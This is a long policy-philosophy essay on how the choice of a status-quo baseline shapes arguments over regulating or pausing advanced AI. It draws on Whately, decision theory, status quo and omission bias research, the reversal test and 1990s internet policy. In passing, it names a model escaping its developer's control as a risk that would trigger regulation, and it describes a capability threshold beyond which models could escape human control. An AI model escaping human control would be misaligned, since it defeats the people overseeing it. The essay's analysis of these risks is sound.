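# Which state of affairs counts as the status quo in AI development

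## What a baseline does in an argument about AI

In law, politics and ordinary argument, people who want to change the status quo, or existing state of affairs, usually have to give reasons before anyone has to defend it. This convention works well enough when everyone agrees on what the status quo is. In disputes over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people often disagree about that, and much then depends on the choice of a baseline, the state of affairs against which they measure a change, harm or benefit.

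In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Montana's *Right to compute* statute (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Both call for a demonstration, but OpenAI's proposal would require it of developers who want to build a more capable system, while Montana's statute requires it of a government that wants to restrict computing. Neither passage estimates how dangerous AI is. Two people who agreed on every such estimate could still choose different rules, because they would disagree about which state of affairs is the default and needs no justification.

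By the end of 2026, the choice of baseline had become a practical question. In June of that year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a 60- to 90-day pause before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and a government power to block training or release. It was his second such appeal in eleven weeks. Between the two appeals, the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new law had followed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called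 the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant firms can afford and start-ups cannot. Sacks was measuring the costs of the rules against a world without them, while Amodei was measuring the risks of the next model against a world without that model.

### Three meanings of "status quo"

The present-state baseline is the world as it is now. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so on this baseline anyone who sets out to build it is proposing a very large change. The baseline is slightly ambiguous, though. VandeHei and Allen relay reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Those models are part of the world as it is now, but the public has not experienced them.

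A trajectory baseline is the world as it will become if AI development continues on its present course. On this baseline, people should already expect next year's models, with whatever cures or accidents they bring, so a ban takes something away. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for safeguards at each threshold but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so it seems to treat continued building as the normal course and the thresholds as checkpoints along it. Because a trajectory is a forecast, two people can extrapolate differently from Amodei's four years of progress and end up with different baselines while using the same words.

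The policy baseline consists of the laws and rules now in force, however the technology develops under them. In the United States these rules leave companies largely free to train larger models, so keeping the rules currently has much the same effect as keeping the trajectory, and speakers easily switch between the two. But the world the laws govern can change drastically even if the legislature leaves every law untouched. The rules in force may also determine who has to prove what. Montana's have done so since the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, the date given in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

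A pause on training pulls these meanings apart. Anthropic, as VandeHei and Allen report, recently delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks (pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a great mass of data). The delay held back a change in what Anthropic's models could do, altered the course of development, and left the law where it was. Other actions give other combinations:

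| Action | The world as it is now | The present course of AI development | The rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies go on training larger models | Changes | Continues | Stay the same |
| One company delays its next model by choice | Stays, as far as that company's models go | Breaks off for a while | Stay the same |
| A new law halts training everywhere | Stays | Breaks off | Change |
| A new law requires audits and lets training go on | Changes | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Change |

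So one person can object that a pause would upset the status quo, another can reply that it would preserve it, and both can be right. The same goes for longer pauses, such as the six months that an open letter requested in 2023. But some things would keep changing during any pause. If one company pauses, its rivals keep training models. Even if every company paused, only the models would stay the same, and people would keep finding new uses for them.

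### Presumption and burden of proof

In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), the English churchman and logician Richard Whately gave a classic statement of the idea that whoever wants a change must make the case for it. A presumption in favour of a claim, he explains in the fifth edition, is a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it, and the burden of proof lies on whoever disputes it. This does not mean that the claim is probably true. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent has decided only that the accusers must prove their case. If it had concluded that he was probably innocent, it ought to release him at once. Whately compares the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who can hold it against any attack but may lose if they forget their advantage and march out to fight in the open.

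On Whately's account, every existing institution has this advantage. His stated reason is only that a change "is not a good in itself", so anyone who demands one should justify it by showing both that the present arrangement has faults and that a change for the better is possible.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use Whately's argument, because the world today has no superintelligence but does have an industry that trains ever larger models and laws that allow it. Whately's word "institution" helps the builders, since it fits an industry or a legal rule better than the absence of a machine. But the reason he gives applies to any change, which helps their opponents, because few changes would be larger than the arrival of superintelligence.

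Whately adds a complication that further helps the builders. When someone proposes lifting an existing restriction, the presumption against change counts against the proposal. But the proposer may answer that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so the restriction's defenders must show that it is necessary to prevent a greater evil. Montana in effect wrote that answer into law. A new restriction on AI is even harder to defend, since it is both a change and a restriction. Its supporters can point to a greater evil, which some of them think could hardly be worse, but under Whately's scheme they have to prove that the restriction is necessary to prevent it.

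Other remarks by Whately make the presumption look less solid as a guide. It favours whichever position is established, so it can change sides. The burden of proof lay on the apostles when they first preached Christianity, but passed to those who denied Christianity once it was established. Similarly, a company might have to justify an AI model before release and have the presumption in its favour a year later, without having proved anything in between. Whately also allows the presumption to lie on different sides for different people. When an Anglican and a Presbyterian argue about their churches, each has a presumption in favour of their own church. An engineer at an AI company and a citizen who never asked for the product might likewise each have a presumption in favour of their own starting point, and Whately's rule would not settle which starting point counts.

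Whately makes a more usable point about the Reformation, which is that the reformers had to justify each thing they changed and nothing they left alone. The burden of proof therefore applies separately to each part of a proposal. A bill that combines audits with a halt on training contains two changes of very different size, and a good argument against the halt is not an argument against the audits.

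"Burden of proof" is a loose phrase that covers two separate duties in law. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for a question to be considered. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge or jury remains unconvinced after all the evidence is in. The standard of proof sets how convinced they have to be: more likely than not in most civil cases, beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

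Proposals about AI differ along each of these lines. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes a Politico report on a bill that Anthropic had been showing to federal lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The burden of persuasion would rest on the government. The figures define what the government would have to prove, but not how strong its proof would have to be.

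*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single joint effort to build artificial general intelligence, places the burden of proof on the developers. They would have to supply a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Other dangerous industries are regulated this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, requires evidence that a reactor design's expected frequency of large core meltdowns is below one in 10,000 years. By the paper's own account, science does not yet permit a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If regulators insisted on one, nobody could build such models, even if they were harmless. Under Anthropic's bill, with the same state of knowledge, a danger that nobody could yet demonstrate would not stop any model from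 being built, even if the danger were real.

Intermediate arrangements are possible, because a duty to produce evidence is compatible with a presumption against restriction. Amodei seems to favor both. His risk assessments and audits would require companies to produce evidence, which makes sense because the companies have the models, and courts often put this duty on the party that has the facts. He also wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that regulation should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done", partly because people who doubt the risks might turn out to be right.

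The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden. OpenAI's principle puts the burden on builders but requires only "sufficient" safeguards. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read it as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That may be too harsh on a short document meant as a starting point, but a duty to prove something doesn't necessarily rule anything out if the document doesn't specify how much proof is enough.

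### When the choice of baseline changes the answer

In one common way of deciding, the baseline makes no difference at all. To find the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Call the expected values of two options E(A) and E(B), and let r be the value of the baseline, whatever it is. Measured from the baseline, the options are worth E(A) − r and E(B) − r. Subtract one from the other and r drops out:

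(E(A) − r) − (E(B) − r) = E(A) − E(B)

In an invented example, continuing AI development brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 500 with probability 0.1, compared with stopping, so its expected value is 90 − 50 = +40. With stopping as the baseline, continuing is worth +40 and stopping is worth 0. Making continuing the baseline lowers both values by 40, to 0 and −40. Continuing is 40 ahead either way, so someone who compares the options by expected value has no reason to argue about which one is the status quo.

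If losses count double, the decision maker chooses whichever option is the baseline, even though the probabilities and outcomes stay the same. Measured from stopping, continuing scores 90 − (2 × 50) = −10, so the decision maker stops. Measuring from continuing requires comparing the options separately in each possible future. In the good future, which has probability 0.9, stopping forfeits 100, so it contributes 0.9 × (2 × −100) = −180. In the bad future, which has probability 0.1, stopping avoids a loss of 500, so it contributes 0.1 × 500 = +50. Stopping therefore scores −130, and the decision maker continues.

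The comparison has to be made future by future because a trajectory is uncertain. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people weigh gains and losses from a reference point, originally required that point to be certain. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008), in *Third-generation prospect theory*, extended it to reference points that are themselves gambles. In their example, a lottery has 100 tickets and a single prize of £100, and someone who holds ticket 1 can swap it for ticket 2. The tickets are equally good, but swapping brings a one-in-100 chance of ending up £100 worse off than by keeping ticket 1, and the same chance of ending up £100 better off. If losses weigh more than gains, the owner of ticket 1 refuses, and the owner of ticket 2 would refuse the opposite swap.

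Schmidt and colleagues also prove a general result about the sum of two scores, option A's score from baseline B and option B's score from baseline A. The sum depends on λ, the weight on losses, which is 1 when losses and gains count equally. Leaving aside two further adjustments in their model, the sum is (1 − λ) times the total of A's expected advantage where A does better and B's expected advantage where B does better. In the example, that is (1 − 2) × (90 + 50) = −140, which is the sum of −10 and −130. Whenever λ is above 1 and the options differ at all, the sum is negative, so at least one score must be negative. Nobody with such preferences would therefore want both to switch from A to B and to switch from B to A.

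The two scores are not always both negative. In the example, continuing scores 90 − 50λ from the baseline of stopping, which stays positive until λ reaches 1.8. Below that, continuing wins from either baseline. According to Schmidt and colleagues, values of λ between 1 and 2.5 cover a fairly wide range of the experimental evidence, so a weight of 2 is plausible but not certain. One of the adjustments the example leaves out also matters here, because people tend to feel each additional unit of gain or loss less than the one before. If value grows only with the square root of the amount, which is at the strong end of what Schmidt and colleagues regard as typical, continuing scores about +4.5 from the baseline of stopping even with losses doubled, and the baselines no longer conflict.

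The theory was meant to predict how people choose, and experiments do find that people prefer existing options. Whether they should is a separate question. Anyone who thinks the double weight is a mistake can drop it, and the baseline cancels out again. Others may defend the weight because they believe losing what you have is worse than missing what you never had. They then have a reason to prefer the present-state baseline, because nobody has the 100 yet and the −180 counts as losses benefits that are only forecast. A patient counting on a treatment still in development might object that missing it would also be a loss.

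Baselines also matter to anyone who thinks it is wrong to harm people even for the sake of a greater good. On the usual account, harming people means making them worse off, which requires a point of comparison. If stopping is the baseline, developers who continue expose people to a one-in-ten chance of losing 500, and a strict rule against imposing such risks forbids this despite the +40. If the baseline is continuing, a government that stops developers deprives people of a likely gain of 100, and the rule forbids stopping if depriving people of a gain counts as harming them. Supporters of a halt can answer that withholding a benefit is different from inflicting an injury, since an official who delays a cure did not make the patient ill. Their opponents can reply that the official blocked a cure that was on its way.

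In the last case, the evidence is weak. Suppose nobody knows the probability p of the bad outcome. The expected value of continuing is then 100(1 − p) − 500p, or 100 − 600p, which is positive only when p is below one in six. If competent people put p anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, the expected value ranges from +94 to −200. A decision maker willing to use a single best estimate of p can still decide without a default, but a court or legislature that waits for proof can't, so the default determines the outcome. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that if neither side brings evidence at trial, whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

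Better evidence would not necessarily move such a body away from its default, because a demanding standard of proof can keep the default in place even when everyone knows the risk, p. If builders must show that p is below one in 10,000, a known risk of 5 per cent stops them, although continuing would be worth +70. If their opponents must show that p is above one half, development goes ahead at a known risk of 30 per cent, although continuing would be worth −80.

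## Experiments on status quo bias and a test for it

The example with doubled losses shows how the choice of baseline could change a decision. Psychologists and economists have measured how much an existing option influences people, mostly in choices about budgets, medicines and pensions. Philosophers have proposed a way to check whether someone who prefers the existing state of affairs has any reason other than that it already exists.

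A preference for the status quo isn't necessarily a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference" for an option because it preserves the status quo. It describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered a swap. About half the students should have received the gift they liked less, yet some 90 per cent kept what they had. This suggests bias, although the students may have grown fond of their mugs in those few minutes, which wouldn't be irrational.

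### How strongly people prefer an existing option

Fondness can explain less when the choices are imaginary and only the wording differs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires of this kind to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Each student saw only one version of the question. In the neutral version, the money is not yet invested. In the others, the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments, and the student can leave it there or move it at negligible cost.

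Among students who saw all four options, 32 per cent chose the municipal bonds in the neutral version, 47 per cent when the great-uncle already owned them, and 21 per cent when he owned something else. The gap was larger for a question about a road-safety budget. Only 18 per cent of students preferred a 70–30 split between safer cars and safer highways when there was no existing split, but 52 per cent kept that split when the agency already had it. Some of these groups had fewer than 30 students, so the individual figures are imprecise, but most options in the questionnaire followed the same pattern.

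Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up the results in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then roughly:

share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

An option that half the students would choose on equal terms therefore gets about 58 per cent as the status quo and 42 per cent as the alternative. In a two-way choice, an option with 40 per cent support on equal terms would just win if it were the status quo. The equations fit a case in which about one student in six chose whatever was labelled the status quo and the rest ignored the label. The averages are also consistent with every student leaning slightly towards the status quo.

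The effect also appeared when students could pick any amount along a scale. Playing water commissioners in a drought, they had to divide water between a town and its farmers, knowing what the previous commissioner had done. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when their predecessor had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when their predecessor had given it 300,000, so the earlier allocation influenced their answers without fully determining them.

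The participants were unpaid students who had about 20 minutes for the whole questionnaire. In real life it is harder to tell a bias from a settled preference, because someone who renews the same health plan every year may just like it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared Harvard employees who had joined a health plan before 1980 with new employees, who had no plan to keep. Among people aged 32 to 41, 33 per cent of those who had joined before 1980 had the standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, the dominant plan in 1980, but only 12 per cent of the new employees chose it. In most years fewer than 4 per cent of employees switched plans.

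Some of the older members may have had good reason to stay. Blue Cross let them choose their doctors, and a person who had seen the same doctor for ten years could lose that doctor by switching. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan with the same freedom, 466 of its members, about 5 per cent of all enrolled employees, moved to it within a year. This suggests that habit was not the only reason members had stayed.

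The pension data are weaker evidence of status quo bias, because people who never changed how they divided their contributions may have had no reason to. American university staff could change, once a year and for free, how they split new contributions between a fund of bonds and property and a fund of shares. Only 28 per cent had ever done so. But newcomers chose much the same divisions as longer-standing members. Among people in their forties, 50 per cent of newcomers and 49 per cent of longer-standing members put half into each fund.

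Bostrom and Ord cite a more striking case from California, where one group of electricity customers had much more reliable service than another. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the well-served customers preferred the service they had, and under 6 per cent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the badly served customers, 58 per cent preferred their own service and under 6 per cent wanted the better one. It would be odd if so many people happened to live where the service suited them, though some of the badly served customers may have arranged their lives around power cuts.

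The questionnaire results have mostly held up. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions with American online workers, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second, and registered their plans in advance. They found the bias again in the questions about the road-safety budget, the inheritance and a choice of academic jobs, but little or none in the question about the colour of a new car. Their guess, which they had no way to test, is that people know which colours they like and can change an order at no cost, whereas the other questions leave room to imagine costs that the text doesn't mention.

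In the replication, participants given a status quo had to identify it correctly before they saw the options, which may have made it more prominent than it was in the 1988 study. Xiao and colleagues also point out that they tested only the effect of wording, since no participant was keeping or giving up a choice they had made themselves.

Xiao and colleagues found the strongest bias in the budget question, which is the one most like AI policy because it concerns a public decision with uncertain results. They suggest that participants may have assumed the existing budget had already passed other people's scrutiny. That assumption is sensible for a budget but poor for the speed of AI development, because no agency ever compared several speeds and picked the present one.

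### Doing nothing while the world changes

In most of these experiments, people kept the status quo by doing nothing, so they may have preferred inaction to action and cared little about the status quo itself. Omission bias is a related tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm that follows from not acting.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a story that experimenters used to test for omission bias. A tennis player named John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent orders the dressing before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse in the first ending, and none thought he behaved worse in the second.

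In experiments that Ritov and Baron published in 1990, the same tendency led some people to accept a greater risk of death. They asked participants to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. They then asked how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 participants would tolerate before refusing to vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's chances would accept anything below 10. Most participants gave a figure well below 9, and the reluctant ones averaged about 5.

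In a later version with 41 participants, Baron and Ritov found that 34 per cent would probably refuse a vaccine that carried half the risk of the flu, and about 20 per cent would probably refuse one that carried a tenth. Participants were less reluctant when the vaccine killed nobody and the only deaths came from flu it had failed to prevent.

*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) successfully repeated, with 313 people, an omission bias experiment from the paper that contained the tennis story. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines results from 13 articles and finds an average effect of 0.45, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily. Omission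 bias is probably real, but it may affect how people judge an official afterwards more than what the official decides.

*Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) used scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted to separate the two biases. Participants still preferred to do nothing, even though this meant giving up the status quo. Baron and Ritov recall that when both options required action, participants showed no preference for the existing state. That would make status quo bias little more than omission bias, but another psychologist, Schweitzer, did find a preference for the status quo when inaction wasn't an option.

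One of the 1994 experiments resembles the situation in AI because no participant could keep things as they were. Baron and Ritov asked 89 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that their level would change next year whatever they did. In a typical case, the level began at 50 per cent above normal. The current medicine would bring it to 40 per cent above normal and a new one to 30, or the other way round. In half the cases, the pharmacy would keep supplying the current medicine unless the patient asked for a change. In the other half, the patient had to choose between the two.

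When patients had the option of doing nothing, 44 per cent of participants rated inaction above action that led to the same result, and 22 per cent did the reverse. When patients had to choose between their current medicine and a new one, there was no clear difference, with 30 per cent of participants favouring the current medicine and 25 per cent the new one. Participants seemed to prefer inaction, with no particular preference for the medicine already in use.

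A different experiment, with 63 people, did find some preference for current conditions. Participants gave advice about pension funds and trade policies on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated a given interest rate or unemployment rate about 7 or 8 points higher when it matched the current rate than when it was a change, whether or not reaching it required action.

In AI, the two biases can favour opposite choices, because the world keeps changing while the legislature does nothing. Omission bias would incline a legislator to let the change continue, while a bias towards the present state of the world would incline them to stop it.

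For companies, unlike lawmakers, training a larger model is an action. Omission bias therefore makes respondents less likely to support a ban if survey researchers ask what lawmakers should do, and less likely to support training the next model if they ask what companies should do. The same respondent could oppose both without having any view about the risks.

A survey experiment on AI would therefore have to vary which option it describes as the existing state of affairs separately from which option requires somebody to act. It would also have to keep the outcomes the same, as the cholesterol experiment did. Asking half the sample about "pausing AI" and the other half about "letting AI continue" changes both the description and the need to act, and probably changes people's beliefs about the outcomes too.

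### The reversal test

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that the baseline influences people in general, not whether a particular person who opposes a change has a good reason. Bostrom and Ord devised their reversal test to check this, with the genetic enhancement of human intelligence as their main example. Many people think raising intelligence would do more harm than good even if the procedure were medically safe, because people might, for instance, get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower intelligence safely. Hardly any would say yes, so the rest must think human intelligence is already at or near its best level, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

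The test has four steps:

1. Find a quantity that someone doesn't want to change in one direction because the consequences would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad overall.
3. If the person says yes, ask why no change to this quantity could improve matters.
4. If the person can't give a reason, suspect status quo bias.

When a quantity can take a wide range of values, only a few of them are best, so the actual value is unlikely to be one of those by chance. LessWrong's *reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord's conclusion that the "burden of proof shifts to those who maintain" that it is one of the best. The page applies this to lifespan, arguing that people who think longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the present length is about right.

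The weight of this burden is open to dispute. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to describe it more clearly and that they overlook one way of meeting it. The most sensible reading is probably that the person has to give a reason but doesn't have to prove it. Someone who can't give one might still be right by luck, and failing the test doesn't show that the change would be good.

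Someone who opposes slowing AI progress because people would wait longer for cures can be asked whether speeding it up would be good. If they say yes, they want a faster pace than today's and have no special attachment to the present one, so the test ends there. If they say no, perhaps because faster progress would leave too little time to test the models, they accept that cures have to be weighed against testing, and they need a reason to think today's pace gets the balance right. Today's pace depends on the supply of chips, the mood of investors and what researchers happen to have discovered, and there is no obvious reason why these should produce the best pace for society. If progress has quickened since 2023, anyone who defended the pace then and defends the current pace now must also explain why the best pace has quickened too.

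Rivalry between countries is a more promising answer. An American official might oppose slowing American companies because Chinese ones would catch up, and oppose speeding them up because the Chinese would respond and both sides would cut corners. That is a real reason for one country not to change its pace alone, but the same official could consistently want the whole world to slow down.

The test is just as awkward for someone who wants to keep AI at today's level of capability, who must say whether it would be good to go back to the models of 2023. A person who says yes has no status quo bias but now has to defend a more ambitious proposal. If they say no because today's models are too useful to give up, they can't reject more capable models just because those would be more dangerous, since today's models were presumably more dangerous than those of 2023. They have to explain why the extra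 danger was worth accepting until now but any further increase would not be.

One possible explanation is that danger rises gently with capability up to a threshold where models can escape human control, then rises steeply, and that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Someone could then oppose increasing capability because they believe that today's level is below the threshold and the next level might not be, even if they don't believe that today's level is the best one.

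The reversal test doesn't help with yes-or-no questions. Superintelligence either exists or it doesn't, and while it doesn't, creating it has no opposite change to ask about. To use the test, one has to treat superintelligence as a point on a scale of capability, which people who expect a sudden break would reject. Clarke argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

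### The double reversal test

A person may oppose changes in both directions because change itself has drawbacks, and this is hard to distinguish from bias with the simple test. Bostrom and Ord therefore add the double reversal test, a story in two stages. In the first stage, a chemical gets into the water supply and is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would presumably want the therapy, since it would keep intelligence where it is.

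In the second stage, years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. Because the therapy is permanent, people will then become more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Anyone who thinks people shouldn't prevent this, for example by poisoning the water again, apparently prefers the higher level of intelligence once it no longer looks like a departure from the status quo. That gives them a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even if the water had never been contaminated.

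A similar scenario can be applied to the pace of AI. Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and is about to halve the pace of progress. The government could prevent the slowdown by funding research into more efficient training methods, and someone who opposes slowing AI would probably approve. When the factories reopen, the new methods will push progress above today's pace. If that person wouldn't want to withhold the methods at that point, they should probably favour funding them now, even without an earthquake.

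In the opposite version of the story, a discovery is about to double the pace of progress, and the government keeps the pace at today's level by requiring long safety tests. Later the discovery stops speeding up progress, and the tests hold the pace below today's level. Someone who would keep the tests at that point has a reason to want them today.

Someone who hears both stories might choose to keep the faster pace at the end of the first and the slower pace at the end of the second. They would then have to think that today's pace is worse than both a faster one and a slower one, which is hard to believe. More likely, they are accepting whatever pace is already in place.

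### Good reasons for staying put

Transition costs are the most ordinary reason to keep the status quo, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that they can make doing so rational. They are most likely to justify staying when the existing state is close to the best one. As an invented example, suppose the best pace of AI progress is p times today's, and staying at today's pace causes a loss of 100(p − 1)². If the best pace is 10 per cent faster than today's, the loss is 1. If it is twice as fast, the loss is 100. If any change of pace causes a loss of 4 through broken contracts and wasted equipment, staying is better whenever p is between 0.8 and 1.2.

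So a defender of today's pace need only claim that it is close enough to the best pace that changing it isn't worth the disruption. But this defence fails if the best pace is half or double today's, and many people on both sides think the gap is at least that large. A government could also phase in a change, which would make the transition less disruptive and narrow the range of paces the defence can justify.

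Another reason is that some changes are irreversible. In the earlier example, continuing AI development had a 0.9 chance of gaining 100, but its expected value was only +40 because of the possible loss. Suppose that waiting a few years would reveal which outcome was coming. Developers could then continue only in the good case, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 100 = 90, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting would be better as long as that loss was less than 50.

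This argument favours today's level of capability, even if that level is not ideal, because people can raise it later but may be unable to lower it. The argument holds only if people learn something while they wait. If they learned nothing, waiting would bring only losses, some of them irreversible, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure.

People can also treat the present as evidence. In a follow-up to the vaccine experiment, Baron and Ritov told 29 people how many children the flu had killed recently and gave them a forecast for the coming year. Although the forecast was always the same, 16 people were more willing to vaccinate when the recent death rate had been higher. Six of them explained that past deaths help predict future ones. They were discounting the forecast rather than showing an irrational attachment to last year's numbers.

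Nobody has a reliable forecast for AI, which makes it more reasonable to rely on what has already happened. People have lived with today's public models and survived, which is some evidence that those models don't cause immediate catastrophe, though it is weaker evidence against harms that build up slowly. This evidence supports keeping today's level more than keeping today's pace, because a steady pace keeps producing models that nobody has lived with. But if people also survive next year's models, the same evidence will support those models, so the argument favours moving up slowly and checking at each stage over stopping for good.

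The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different kind of reason in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He held that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when somewhat better replacements are available. Someone who would swap any painting for a slightly finer one cares about the amount of beauty but not about any particular painting. Cohen didn't extend this protection to injustice, which has no value to preserve. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel used a similar idea to argue that what psychologists call status quo bias is sometimes fully rational.

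If Cohen and Nebel are right, a person can fail the reversal test and still be reasonable. When asked why no change would be an improvement, they can answer that one might well be, but that it would destroy something they have reason to keep. This could justify some of the behaviour that Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute to bias. They describe a West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the winding streets they were losing. The new layout may have preserved something of how they lived together, even though it was only a copy of the old town. It is much harder to see what anyone would cherish in a 70–30 split of a road-safety budget, yet the experimental effect was strong there too.

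For AI, Cohen's argument supports the present-state baseline more than a trajectory. People value crafts, languages and forms of self-government that already exist, while next year's models don't exist yet, and a rate of progress is an odd thing to be attached to. But the argument protects those existing things only if more capable AI would destroy them, and the absence of superintelligence isn't valuable in itself. Living people are also among the valuable things that already exist. Many of them are ill, and if faster progress would bring a cure in time, Cohen's reason for preserving what exists would be a reason to speed up AI development.

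## The 1997 US internet policy and the freedom to release software without permission

An American company can normally release a new program as soon as it is finished, without asking the government. Companies have this freedom without a statute granting it, because Congress never passed a general law requiring approval for software. In the 1990s the federal government made it a deliberate policy not to require approval. Opponents of AI regulation often treat that policy as the natural state of affairs, so anyone who wants to require licences for powerful models has to argue against it.

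The freedom to release software without permission always had exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration reviews software that works as a medical device, and aviation regulators certify the software in airliners. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in early 2000.

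### The rules of 1996 and 1997

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message from an anonymous user. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive material. A service that screened nothing would have been safer from such a claim. Congress reversed this result in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main clause bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith. The victim of a defamatory post can still sue whoever wrote it, and Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

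Congress changed defamation law in the internet industry's favour just after Prodigy had learned that the ordinary law applied to it. Yet in the statute's declaration of policy, Congress promised to preserve the "vibrant and competitive free market that presently exists" for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House set out a similar approach to online trade in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Eighteen federal agencies produced it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president. Magaziner called it a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). The Framework has five principles:

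1. Private companies should lead, and governments should encourage them to regulate themselves where possible.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions, including new taxes and unnecessary procedures.
3. Where government has to act, it should provide a simple and predictable legal environment, based on contracts more than on top-down rules.
4. Governments should recognise what is unusual about the internet, such as its decentralised structure.
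5. The same principles should apply across state and national borders.

President Clinton also directed the heads of federal agencies to let these principles guide all their work on electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

The fourth principle sets a burden of proof for regulation, which the administration wanted only where it was necessary to achieve an "important goal on which there is a broad consensus". Montana's 2025 statute on computing also requires a regulation to be necessary and to serve a weighty purpose, but a government can meet that requirement even if half the public disagrees. Under the 1997 wording, a sizeable minority could block a regulation by disputing its goal, however good the evidence for it.

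The Framework gave the presumption to private freedom, whether a restriction was old or new. The administration warned against assuming that sixty years of telephone, radio and television regulation would fit the internet, and it wanted officials to revise or abolish existing laws that hindered online trade. On Whately's account, by contrast, the presumption is against anyone who wants to repeal an old rule.

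The administration also wanted countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It evidently understood that whichever arrangement came first would be hard to replace.

The expected stakes were modest compared with those in today's AI disputes. The administration thought online commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and it worried about fraud, piracy, privacy and unenforceable contracts. On electronic payments, it advised against rigid rules in the near term and preferred to monitor experiments case by case, but it accepted that government might later have to act to protect consumers and keep payment systems sound.

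### Thierer's case for acting after the harm

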